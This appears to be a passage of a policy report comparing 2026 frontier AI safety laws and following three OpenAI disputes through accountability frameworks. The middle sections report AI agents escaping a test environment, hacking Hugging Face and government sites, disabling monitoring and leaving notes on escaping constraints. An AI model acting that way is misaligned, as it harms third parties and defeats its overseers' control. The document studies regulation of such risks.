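Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that it made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028. A company that later becomes a large developer has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

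The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including passages that the developer has hidden from the public. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it may not make the payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. However, the developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and take no notes.

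The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied with its framework and disclosure duties, and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. Someone at Larkmoor would therefore have to tell an informed outsider why the company released its model before finishing the tests. None of the American laws discussed so far guarantees even that much questioning.

However, the auditor assesses compliance and has no duty to decide whether the company's safety plan is any good. If Larkmoor promised an afternoon of testing and did it, the auditor could find full compliance. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, and might comment there on how brief the testing was. A headline saying that Larkmoor had "passed its safety audit" would still badly mislead readers.

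Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it with redactions and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still withhold the passages that the act allows it to redact. However, another section protects unredacted audit reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to receive some.

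Illinois uses New York's fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and also makes it a violation not to have the audit done. A bad audit result carries no separate fine, but it could show the Attorney General that the company had broken its framework, which can be fined. In the earlier inequality, the audit raises the chance that someone discovers a breach but not the fine for it.

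### The European Union and Japan

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model using methods "reflecting the state of the art", assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model adequately and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations. Under these rules, the European Commission could find Larkmoor's afternoon of testing inadequate and fine the company, even if it had promised nothing more.

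This is an enforced outside standard, but developers have some influence over its content. The act's language is general, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 fills in much of the detail. Companies that sign the code write their own safety frameworks and define their own levels of risk, subject to its requirements. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the act.

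The EU's law gives the public only part of the information it requires from providers. Every provider must publish a summary of its training content, unless the act exempts it, but the technical documentation goes to the Commission's AI Office on request. Signatories to the code send the AI Office their frameworks and reports on their models, and publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

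The Commission gets much more information than the public does, and it can ask questions. It can demand documents and information, get access to the model to evaluate it, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider just for refusing or giving a misleading answer. The EU therefore scores high on the cube for discussion and consequences, even though it makes less information public than California does.

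The Commission's power to fine providers began in August 2026, a year after their duties took effect. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and the maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 takes almost the opposite approach. It mainly encourages research and use. It asks businesses to cooperate with government measures, and lets the government study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and offer guidance and advice. It requires no safety framework and sets no penalties.

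The act is closest to the unenforced disclosure duty, but it doesn't fit any of the four arrangements exactly, because companies can cooperate with the government without disclosing anything in particular. This comparison may understate the act's effect on Japanese companies, which have often followed official guidance without being legally required to, partly because they expect to need the same ministry's goodwill later. A foreign frontier developer may have less to lose by declining to cooperate.

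### California's laws on verifiers and auditors

In September 2026 California added two laws about the people who check AI systems. Neither requires a frontier developer to let them in.

The final text of the bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations" with recognised expertise in assessing AI risk. These organisations must report each year on their own methods and on any changes in their funding or governance, but they need not report what they found at any developer.

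SB 813 expressly does not require a developer to hire an auditor, but it offers a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Larkmoor might pay for an audit now so that it can present this evidence to a jury later.

The second law regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it requires a public registry by 1 January 2029, after which nobody may conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering. Auditors must meet independence standards, and the public can report misconduct. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules from the registry and refer cases to the Attorney General.

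The two laws hold auditors to an enforced outside standard but create no accountability arrangement for developers, whose position under SB 53 is unchanged. They could make a future audit requirement work better, because the state would already have rules about who may do the audits. At present, a company that doesn't want to be examined can avoid both laws by not hiring an auditor.

### The laws compared

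The scores below are rough judgements about what each law provides for. Brandsma and Schillemans designed their cube to map accountability in practice, so a power that officials never use would score lower on the cube than it does here. New York and Illinois share California's gap for smaller developers.

| Law | Status in October 2026 | Maximum fine for a developer | Arrangement | Information | Discussion | Consequences |
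|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Enforced own commitments (unenforced disclosure duty for smaller developers) | High | Low | Low |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Starts January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Enforced own commitments | High | Low, but the office can add reporting rules | Low |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frameworks and audits start January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Enforced own commitments | High, with an audit | Medium | Low |
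| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforced outside standard | High for the Commission, low for the public | High | High |
| Japan AI Promotion Act | In force since 2025 | None | Closest to an unenforced disclosure duty | Low | Low | Low and informal |
| California SB 813 | Starts January 2027, with criteria due by January 2028 | None | None for developers | Voluntary | Voluntary | Low: an audit may count as evidence in court |
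| California AB 1405 | Auditor registry due by January 2029 | None | None for developers, an enforced outside standard for auditors | Low about developers | Low for developers | None for developers |

The three states with fines punish nearly the same things. An American legislator who wanted a stronger law could adopt the Illinois auditor or the New York office, but the law would still not punish a poor plan.

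### How large are the fines?

Whether $1 million is a serious penalty depends on who pays it. The table compares it with the annual revenue of three companies: one at California's threshold; Larkmoor, with a hypothetical revenue of $20 billion; and Alphabet, Google's parent company, which reported about $400 billion for 2025.

| Company | Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue | Time needed to take in $1 million | 3% of revenue |
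|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | $15 million |
| Larkmoor | $20 billion | 0.005% | 26 minutes | $600 million |
| Alphabet | $400 billion | 0.00025% | 79 seconds | $12 billion |

For Alphabet, California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million ÷ $400 billion = 0.0000025, or 0.00025% of turnover. The EU's maximum would be 0.03 × $400 billion = $12 billion, or 12,000 times California's. This assumes that the Commission could count the whole group's turnover, most of which comes from advertising and other businesses. For the company at the threshold, the EU maximum would be €15 million rather than 3% of turnover, because 3% is $15 million, which is worth less than €15 million.

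A company's revenue shows how easily it can pay a fine, but whether the fine deters it depends more on what it gains by breaking the rule. Larkmoor's early release was worth $6 million. Even if the company were certain to pay, California would have to prove seven separate violations at the maximum fine before the penalty exceeded that gain. New York or Illinois would have to prove three ($1 million + $3 million + $3 million = $7 million), if a court treated the second and third as "subsequent" violations.

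With the 20% chance of payment used earlier, the expected penalty in California would exceed the gain only after 31 violations, since 0.2 × $31 million = $6.2 million. In New York or Illinois, it would take 11. Under the EU's maximum fine of $600 million, a 1% chance of paying would match the gain, and any higher chance would make the early release unprofitable on average.

The $6 million is probably too low for a company of this size. Larkmoor takes in about $1.15 billion in three weeks, so if the new model raised revenue by just 1%, releasing it three weeks early would bring in an extra $11.5 million, enough to pay eleven maximum fines in California.

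These comparisons may make the American laws look weaker than they are. A lawsuit by the Attorney General would also bring legal costs, expose embarrassing documents and prompt questions from customers, and some executives would dislike breaking the law whatever the penalty. The comparisons may also make the EU's law look stronger than it is, because 3% is a ceiling and the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. But even a fine of 0.1% would cost Larkmoor $20 million, so a large gap between the two systems would remain even if the Commission were quite lenient.

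### Common misreadings

New York and Illinois both charge a large developer $1,000 a day if it fails to file a "disclosure statement", which mainly covers the company's name, offices, owners and contacts. A company that filed a year late would owe $365,000, on top of its share of the office's costs. The charge doesn't depend on whether the company's models are safe, so a company that filed on time and then released a dangerous model would owe nothing under this provision.

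The same provision bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement, so it can also look like a licence. Neither act lets officials refuse the filing because the model is unsafe. They can ask for more information on the form, which might become useful, but a company that completes it and pays its share has met the condition.

Every frontier developer must report safety incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so. This distinction is also easy to miss. The statement that "developers must report safety incidents or face penalties of up to $1 million" wrongly applies the penalty to all of them.

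Official announcements can mislead too. California's SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework, according to both the statute and a press release on the California State Senate's website. But in the same release, the law's author, Jerry McNerney, praised it for "establishing independent, third-party evaluations of artificial intelligence", which a reader could easily take to mean that California requires developers to undergo them.

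Many mistakes come from relying on summaries of earlier versions of a law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes audit duties in the RAISE Act and gives a start date of 1 July 2027, but the amended act requires no audits and starts six months earlier. GovBuddy's summary of SB 813 describes a new state commission that isn't in the final text further down the same page. Any fine or deadline is worth checking against the enacted version before it is quoted.

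## Following three cases of 2026 from disclosure to outcome

The power to fine a safety report's author is of little use to an Attorney General who never reads the report. Three disputes in 2026, all involving ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, tested what officials would do with their powers. In February a watchdog group accused the company of breaking its own safety framework. In July the company's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into another company's systems. In October an Australian parliamentary hearing considered an OpenAI agent's access to health insurance files.

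### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed promise

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, on 5 February, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, meaning the company thought it might help someone do serious damage by hacking.

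In its framework, OpenAI promises extra safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, the release would also have broken state law, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks.

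OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards apply only if a model combines high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. OpenAI relied on "proxy evaluations", tests that stand in for a direct measurement, and on its own experts' judgement. It admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove the new one lacked the ability. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the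 release.

When a law enforces a company's own commitments, the company gets to interpret them first, and here OpenAI published its interpretation together with the model. If OpenAI had always meant the narrower reading, SB 53 required nothing more of it, but if that reading was a material change, OpenAI had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Only a court could decide which it was, and OpenAI's lawyers would have a reasonable case because the company wrote the disputed sentence.

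#### Published documents, and an official who would not comment

Disclosure worked here much as its supporters hope. The Midas Project could compare a published framework with a published safety report, without needing a leak. SB 53 deserves only part of the credit, because OpenAI was publishing both kinds of document before the law existed. The law added possible fines of up to $1 million per violation.

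The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There are good reasons for this policy, but it leaves outsiders unable to distinguish a confidential inquiry from inaction. They cannot tell from the office's answer whether OpenAI ever had to defend its reading of the framework to an official.

The Midas Project could not make OpenAI explain anything. OpenAI chose to explain itself to a journalist, quickly and in some detail. OpenAI was still accountable to the Attorney General for keeping its promise, both by Philp's definition, because he can demand answers when he suspects a breach, and by Bovens's, because a fine could follow.

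Both verdicts depend on what the Attorney General could have done, so they would be the same whether he had investigated thoroughly or never read the complaint. The accountability cube is more informative here, because a case in which no official asked a question would score close to zero for discussion. Such a case would also affect the next decision, because managers who learn that an ambiguous sentence protects them will think a fine less likely the next time a promise becomes inconvenient.

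Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, remarked that SB 53 requires little of a company beyond adopting a plan of its choice, describing it honestly and not violating it. Larkmoor would have met that standard with its single afternoon of testing. If OpenAI's framework had never promised the safeguards, the Midas Project could have criticised the release but could not have called it a breach.

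### The breach of Hugging Face

The July case began with an accident, though California calls it the predictable result of poor controls. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it.

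OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the public. Incident reports under the law go confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, so outsiders would not necessarily know whether OpenAI had filed one.

This process therefore started because the victim noticed the intrusion, not because of a disclosure duty. Similarly, an undercover reporter, rather than a modern slavery statement, exposed the factory that supplied Boohoo.

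| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, which detects them | None |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the incident | SB 53 required no public announcement |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI | Consumer-protection and data-privacy law |
| August | OpenAI promises stronger safeguards and asks California to widen SB 53 | None: the company chose to |
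| September | California opens a formal investigation and serves a subpoena | The Attorney General's general power to investigate |
| 16 November | California sues | Unfair competition and public nuisance |

#### Did SB 53 require OpenAI to report it?

Most kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53 require actual harm. A loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face a loss of control, and it was one in the ordinary sense, but California has not alleged that anyone was hurt.

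The exception is when a model deceives its developer, which can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI might have had to report the breach on this ground, though each of the law's conditions leaves room for argument.

The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but exploiting a software flaw to reach the internet is not obviously deception. The test was meant to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests might not apply. The deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of damage). California could point to hundreds of agents attacking a company without human direction, and OpenAI could reply that nothing about the Hugging Face incident came near that scale.

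So the breach was probably not reportable as a loss of control, but it may have been reportable as a deception of OpenAI. A later discovery fits the rule on deception better. In early October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so outside a test and concealed it from the company, whether the incident was reportable would depend only on the question of catastrophic risk.

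#### OpenAI's request to widen the law

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) presents this as a reversal by a company that had opposed the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates the opposition to 2024, when the Legislature was considering SB 1047, a tougher bill.

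The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to prevent models from getting around a company's internal controls.

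The request implies that OpenAI thought existing law did not clearly require such monitoring. But OpenAI did not thereby concede that the breach was unreportable, because a company can ask for a clearer rule while believing that the unclear one already applies. SB 53 may still be relevant to the incident, since a large developer's framework has to address cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally, and OpenAI may have made promises there that the July test broke.

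A duty to monitor would also make SB 53 a different kind of law, because it would add a narrow standard that companies don't set themselves. A company would have to monitor even if its framework left monitoring out.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to want this. Once it had decided to pay for better monitoring, a legal requirement would make its competitors pay too. The proposals that Engadget quotes concern what developers must do and would not change the size of the fine. The company also hinted that state laws could become the model for a national standard, which would save it from following different rules in each state. These motives don't make the proposal a bad one, since monitoring is exactly what failed in July.

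Thomas Woodside argued for "evidence-generating policy" on the grounds that legislators would learn from disclosures what later rules should target. Something similar happened here, but the evidence came from an accident and its victim rather than from disclosure.

#### Fifteen attorneys general write a letter

On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to Sam Altman, warning that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy law. None of the 15 states has a frontier AI disclosure law like those of California, New York and Illinois.

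In a letter, the coalition led by Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents, asked it to stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely, and demanded that it not punish whistleblowers. The Iowa Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), describes the letter as a demand for transparency and accountability.

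The letter is a request that OpenAI keep evidence. It contains no questions and no demand to hand anything over. That is a sensible first step for lawyers who may sue later, since a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks penalties in court. But without a demand for an explanation, the letter would not satisfy Philp on its own. It was useful because it made a later demand for an explanation harder to evade.

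Much of its factual content came from journalists and OpenAI's own announcement. The attorneys general quoted press reports that an agent had left notes explaining how others could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. They took the technical terms in their demands from OpenAI's voluntary account, including their phrase for the tests they wanted stopped.

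#### California asks questions

Bonta opened a formal investigation at the beginning of September. He already had unusual leverage over OpenAI, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays POLITICO's reporting. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that committed OpenAI to security measures, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

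At the end of September, the California Attorney General served OpenAI with a subpoena. In his press release, he named two new laws on chatbots and toys that his office was ready to enforce, but he did not mention SB 53. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

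In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports his office's claim that "detailed questions" went unanswered. But Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and will continue to.

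Even by the state's account, the questioning led OpenAI to tell the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

The figure of 80 is the company's own count of losses of control, not of confirmed cyberattacks, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out. Bonta blurred this distinction when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Some of the others may have been trivial, but nobody outside the company can tell how many without the details that the state says it lacks.

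#### Does the lawsuit rest on SB 53?

The first page of the complaint gives two legal grounds, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. Bonta's opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) cites poor safety procedures, testing without oversight and misleading statements in its account of the alleged violations, which does not mention SB 53 either.

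The lawsuit's two claims come from older law, but one of them could still rest on SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and lawyers can prove an unlawful practice by showing that the defendant broke another statute, such as SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which sounds like a breach of SB 53 if those policies were part of the published framework. The titles of the claims don't show whether the lawsuit uses SB 53 this way.

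Bonta has not said why he prefers the older laws, but there are plausible reasons to do so. SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines, while he wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI works. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Bonta also seeks any profits OpenAI gained from the alleged misconduct.

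A public nuisance claim lets a court judge the conduct itself. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. If the court agrees, it won't matter whether OpenAI's framework allowed such tests. In effect, the state is asking for the enforced outside standard that the Legislature left out of SB 53, though it would apply only after something has gone wrong.

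The plaintiff may not get what it wants. California courts have accepted ambitious nuisance claims before. In 2017, an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes. But Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment over opioids in 2021, partly because it thought nuisance law was a poor fit for claims about a company's products. OpenAI could argue that a specific statute regulates its testing and that a judge shouldn't invent a stricter rule.

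#### What OpenAI could lose

The civil penalties look tiny at first. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it has named two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is less than half of SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation.

Courts can count violations differently, however. In a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted individual pieces of marketing material as separate violations. Johnson & Johnson owed about $302 million as a result, at only $1,250 a violation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly misled its users and the public about its safeguards, so a similar count is conceivable here. The range of possible penalties is too wide to give a useful figure for the earlier inequality,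 which tests whether a fine restrains anyone.

A court order might affect OpenAI more than the penalties would. If secure testing slowed its research by several weeks, the delay would matter more than $400,000. OpenAI also could not pay to continue as before, because a company that defies a court order faces contempt proceedings.

#### Accountable to whom, and from when?

In July OpenAI was partly transparent. It published an account of the breach, but it chose what to include and did not have to answer further questions from the public. By Philp's definition, its accountability came from the Attorney General's power to investigate, which existed before he used it. Whether OpenAI was accountable during the dispute over the subpoena, when it was allegedly stonewalling, depends on how one reads "can require". If a right to demand answers is enough, it was. On the stricter reading, the state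 also needs a way to get the answers, and it has one, because a court can enforce a subpoena and order OpenAI to produce documents during the lawsuit.

All of Bovens's elements are present too. OpenAI has to account for its past conduct, an official and then a court can question and judge that conduct, and serious consequences may follow. The case also fits Waldron's forensic accountability, since a court will judge OpenAI's conduct against the law. This remains true even if OpenAI wins, because it will still have had to answer to the court. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

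But little of this accountability comes from SB 53. The same investigation and the same two claims would have been possible in 2025. A legislator in a state with good consumer-protection law but no frontier AI law could fairly conclude that her state already has most of the legal tools California is using.

The case also gives AI companies a reason to disclose less. California drew on OpenAI's own disclosures, some of them voluntary, and Pusateri complains that the state has singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found their systems hacking into places they shouldn't have, and a lawyer at either company might now advise publishing less.

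A reasonable reply is that part of the case concerns statements that were allegedly too reassuring. If a company can be punished for falsely claiming that it watches its agents constantly, it has a reason to be accurate before an accident. That reply doesn't address the 80 incidents. OpenAI gave the state that number, and Bonta put it in the introduction to his complaint against the company. Under a waiver like the one for American pilots, promptly reporting accidental losses of control would not have led to penalties, and OpenAI might have handed over the details as well.

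### The Australian hearing

On 6 October an Australian parliamentary hearing examined an OpenAI agent's access to files of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. California's lawsuit may cover the same events. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models gained access to non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and he refers elsewhere to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. He says OpenAI and third parties discovered such incidents, but it is unclear from his summary who found which.

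In the American case, if the June access took place as alleged, it came weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report it, because taking data injures nobody and involves no deception of the developer. Under a rule that covered intrusions into other organisations' systems, officials might have learned of the access in June, provided that OpenAI had noticed it. The alleged June access is therefore a better argument for the August proposal than the Hugging Face breach, which nobody could have reported before the damage was done.

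#### What an Australian committee can do

Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and demand documents. If a witness lies or refuses to answer, the committee can report this to its house of parliament, which may punish it as a contempt. The Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 allows a house to imprison a person for up to six months or fine them up to A$5,000, and to fine a company up to A$25,000.

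These penalties are for obstructing parliament. If a committee concluded that OpenAI had been reckless with patients' records, it could say so in a report, but neither it nor the house could fine the company for that. The police, the privacy regulator or a court would have to punish the access itself. Like the British public inquiry described earlier, such a hearing combines questioning with an enforced duty to disclose.

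The penalties for silence are also weak against a foreign company. A fine of A$25,000 is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. A committee can summon OpenAI's staff in Australia, but it has no practical way to compel an executive who stays in San Francisco. Houses of parliament rarely punish anyone for contempt. Companies usually send a witness because refusing looks bad and annoys legislators.

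#### Verdicts that depend on the witness

Under Philp's definition, OpenAI was accountable to the committee to the extent that the committee could make it explain its actions. The committee could demand an explanation from employees in Australia. It is much less clear whether it could demand one from the engineers and managers who ran the agents and could say why nobody stopped the agents, because those staff are probably in California.

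Who testified also matters, because it determines who was being held to account. Parliamentary committees often question civil servants about failures that involve a contractor or an outsider. If the witnesses were officials responsible for Medicare, the hearing held the government accountable for protecting the files, and OpenAI was only discussed. If OpenAI's representatives had to explain the agent's conduct, the company was giving an account.

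Bovens would accept the second kind of hearing as accountability, since his list of consequences includes bad publicity from a forum's judgement. OpenAI could also lose government contracts or face a stricter law. Someone who thinks answerability alone is enough could more confidently count the hearing as accountability, because it involves strong powers of questioning on paper but no power to punish the conduct.

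The hearing would have been a fairly good test of whether explanation alone restrains a company if OpenAI had not already promised new safeguards and received a subpoena from California by 6 October. Any improvement after the hearing could have come from those pressures.

### Did anyone's questions make OpenAI more careful?

The table compares the cases. A "yes" means that the case meets the definition, not that OpenAI did anything wrong.

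| Case | What started it | Who could demand an explanation | What OpenAI could lose | Philp | Bovens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | A watchdog compared two published documents | California's Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 | Yes, for keeping its promise | Yes, for keeping its promise |
| Hugging Face | The victim noticed the attack | California's Attorney General, then a court | Profits, freedom to test as it likes, and penalties of uncertain size | Yes | Yes, with the case undecided |
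| Medicare files | Unclear | An Australian parliamentary committee, within its reach | Up to A$25,000 for refusing to answer, plus reputation and contracts | Yes, for staff within reach | Yes, if OpenAI itself had to answer |

Statutory disclosure rules contributed most to the first case, where they made a broken promise a possible offence. Yet that case had the least visible result. OpenAI responded by clarifying what its framework meant, which does not in itself make its models safer.

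The second case produced more change, at least by OpenAI's account. In August, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said it was strengthening controls on its agents, building more isolated environments for testing them and spending much more on ways to intervene quickly. Pusateri has since added that the company notified affected organisations and published technical and independent reports.

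The subpoena came about a month after the August promises, so it cannot have caused them. This seems to count against the view that OpenAI changed because it had to answer, but Bonta said in September that his office had been engaged with the incident from the start, so officials may have been asking informal questions in July.

Expected penalties are just as hard to rule out. OpenAI may have changed its conduct because it expected a lawsuit. Its lawyers could have foreseen one before November, and the fifteen attorneys general had told them on 3 August that someone might sue.

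OpenAI also had reasons to act that had nothing to do with officials. Bonta alleges that swarms of OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. A company in that position would want better containment to protect itself. OpenAI also sells AI agents to businesses, which would not want agents that attack other systems.

All three explanations predict what OpenAI did in August, so we can't tell from its conduct which is right. Comparing it with Anthropic and Meta would help a little. If they tightened their testing just as much without an investigation by California, having to answer Bonta's questions was probably not OpenAI's main reason for doing so. But both companies could also have read about the lawsuit and feared being sued themselves, so we would learn less from the comparison about the effect of expected penalties.

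The promises also don't guarantee better safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, recalls that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies mainly rely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. OpenAI's October finding about agents that could disable monitoring came after it had pledged to strengthen its safeguards. This might mean that the new safeguards were inadequate, or that they caught something the old ones would have missed.

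If the court orders OpenAI to change its testing, the cause of that change will be obvious. The best evidence of why OpenAI made its earlier changes would be the emails and meeting notes in which managers discussed whether to make them and what they feared. California can now demand those documents in the lawsuit.

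## Testing the claim that transparency is necessary but not sufficient

Supporters and critics of disclosure laws often agree that transparency is "necessary but not sufficient". They can agree because the phrase leaves open what transparency is necessary for and who should receive the information. A campaigner can use the phrase to ask for auditors and fines, and a lobbyist to ask legislators to stop at disclosure for now.

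### Accountability and safer conduct

Accountability and safe conduct can each exist without the other. If Larkmoor's engineers tested every model thoroughly and told nobody, the company would be careful, but nobody would have held it to account. If officials questioned the company for weeks and then fined it, they would have held it to account, but it might still release a dangerous model because neither side had understood the risk.

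So transparency is not strictly necessary for safe conduct. A more plausible claim is that a law can make a reluctant company safer only if someone finds out what the company is doing. Even this narrower claim has exceptions. A government could restrain Larkmoor by stopping it from buying computer chips, without learning anything about its tests.

Accountability requires some transparency, almost by definition, because Bovens and Philp both expect the actor to inform somebody. But that can be a single official who keeps the information confidential.

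It is easier to show that transparency is insufficient than to show that it is necessary. Publishing a safety plan doesn't meet even Philp's definition of accountability, and the studies of mines and pay gaps found that conduct improved where somebody could punish a company for what it disclosed. It is less clear whether the *public* has to see the information.

### What bank examiners keep secret

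American bank examiners judge banks on information the public cannot see, which challenges the usual argument that transparency is necessary because nobody can judge what they cannot see. Examiners read a bank's loan files, question its managers and rate it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), based on factors such as its capital, its management and its ability to meet withdrawals. The bank is not allowed to publish its rating. If examiners find a problem, they can privately tell the bank to fix it, and regulators can fine a bank or restrict its business.

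There are good reasons for the secrecy. Publishing a rating of 4 might start a run that makes a weak bank fail, and bankers may speak more freely to examiners who keep what they learn confidential.

A bank in this system is accountable by both Philp's and Bovens's definitions, because it has to explain itself to a well-informed official who can impose consequences on it. So an actor can be accountable without the public seeing its account. The secrecy is only partial, though, and mostly covers what examiners think of the bank. Banks publish their financial results every quarter, and regulators generally have to publish formal enforcement orders.

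Confidentiality also hides what bank examiners fail to do. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, the day after its customers withdrew $42 billion. A review led by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had noticed many of the problems but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them. Depositors and journalists could hardly ask why, because they didn't know the warnings existed. The Federal Reserve published the relevant files seven weeks after the collapse.

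An official may be able to hold a company to account without the public seeing the company's secrets, but the public needs some information to hold the official to account. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a similar problem in AI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The companies faced consequences, but outsiders had little basis for judging whether the officials had been too harsh, too lenient or mistaken.

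California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports in confidence, so it could escape scrutiny in the same way. The office could reduce this problem without naming any developer by publishing how many reports it received, how often it asked for more detail, and what it did next.

### The tobacco documents

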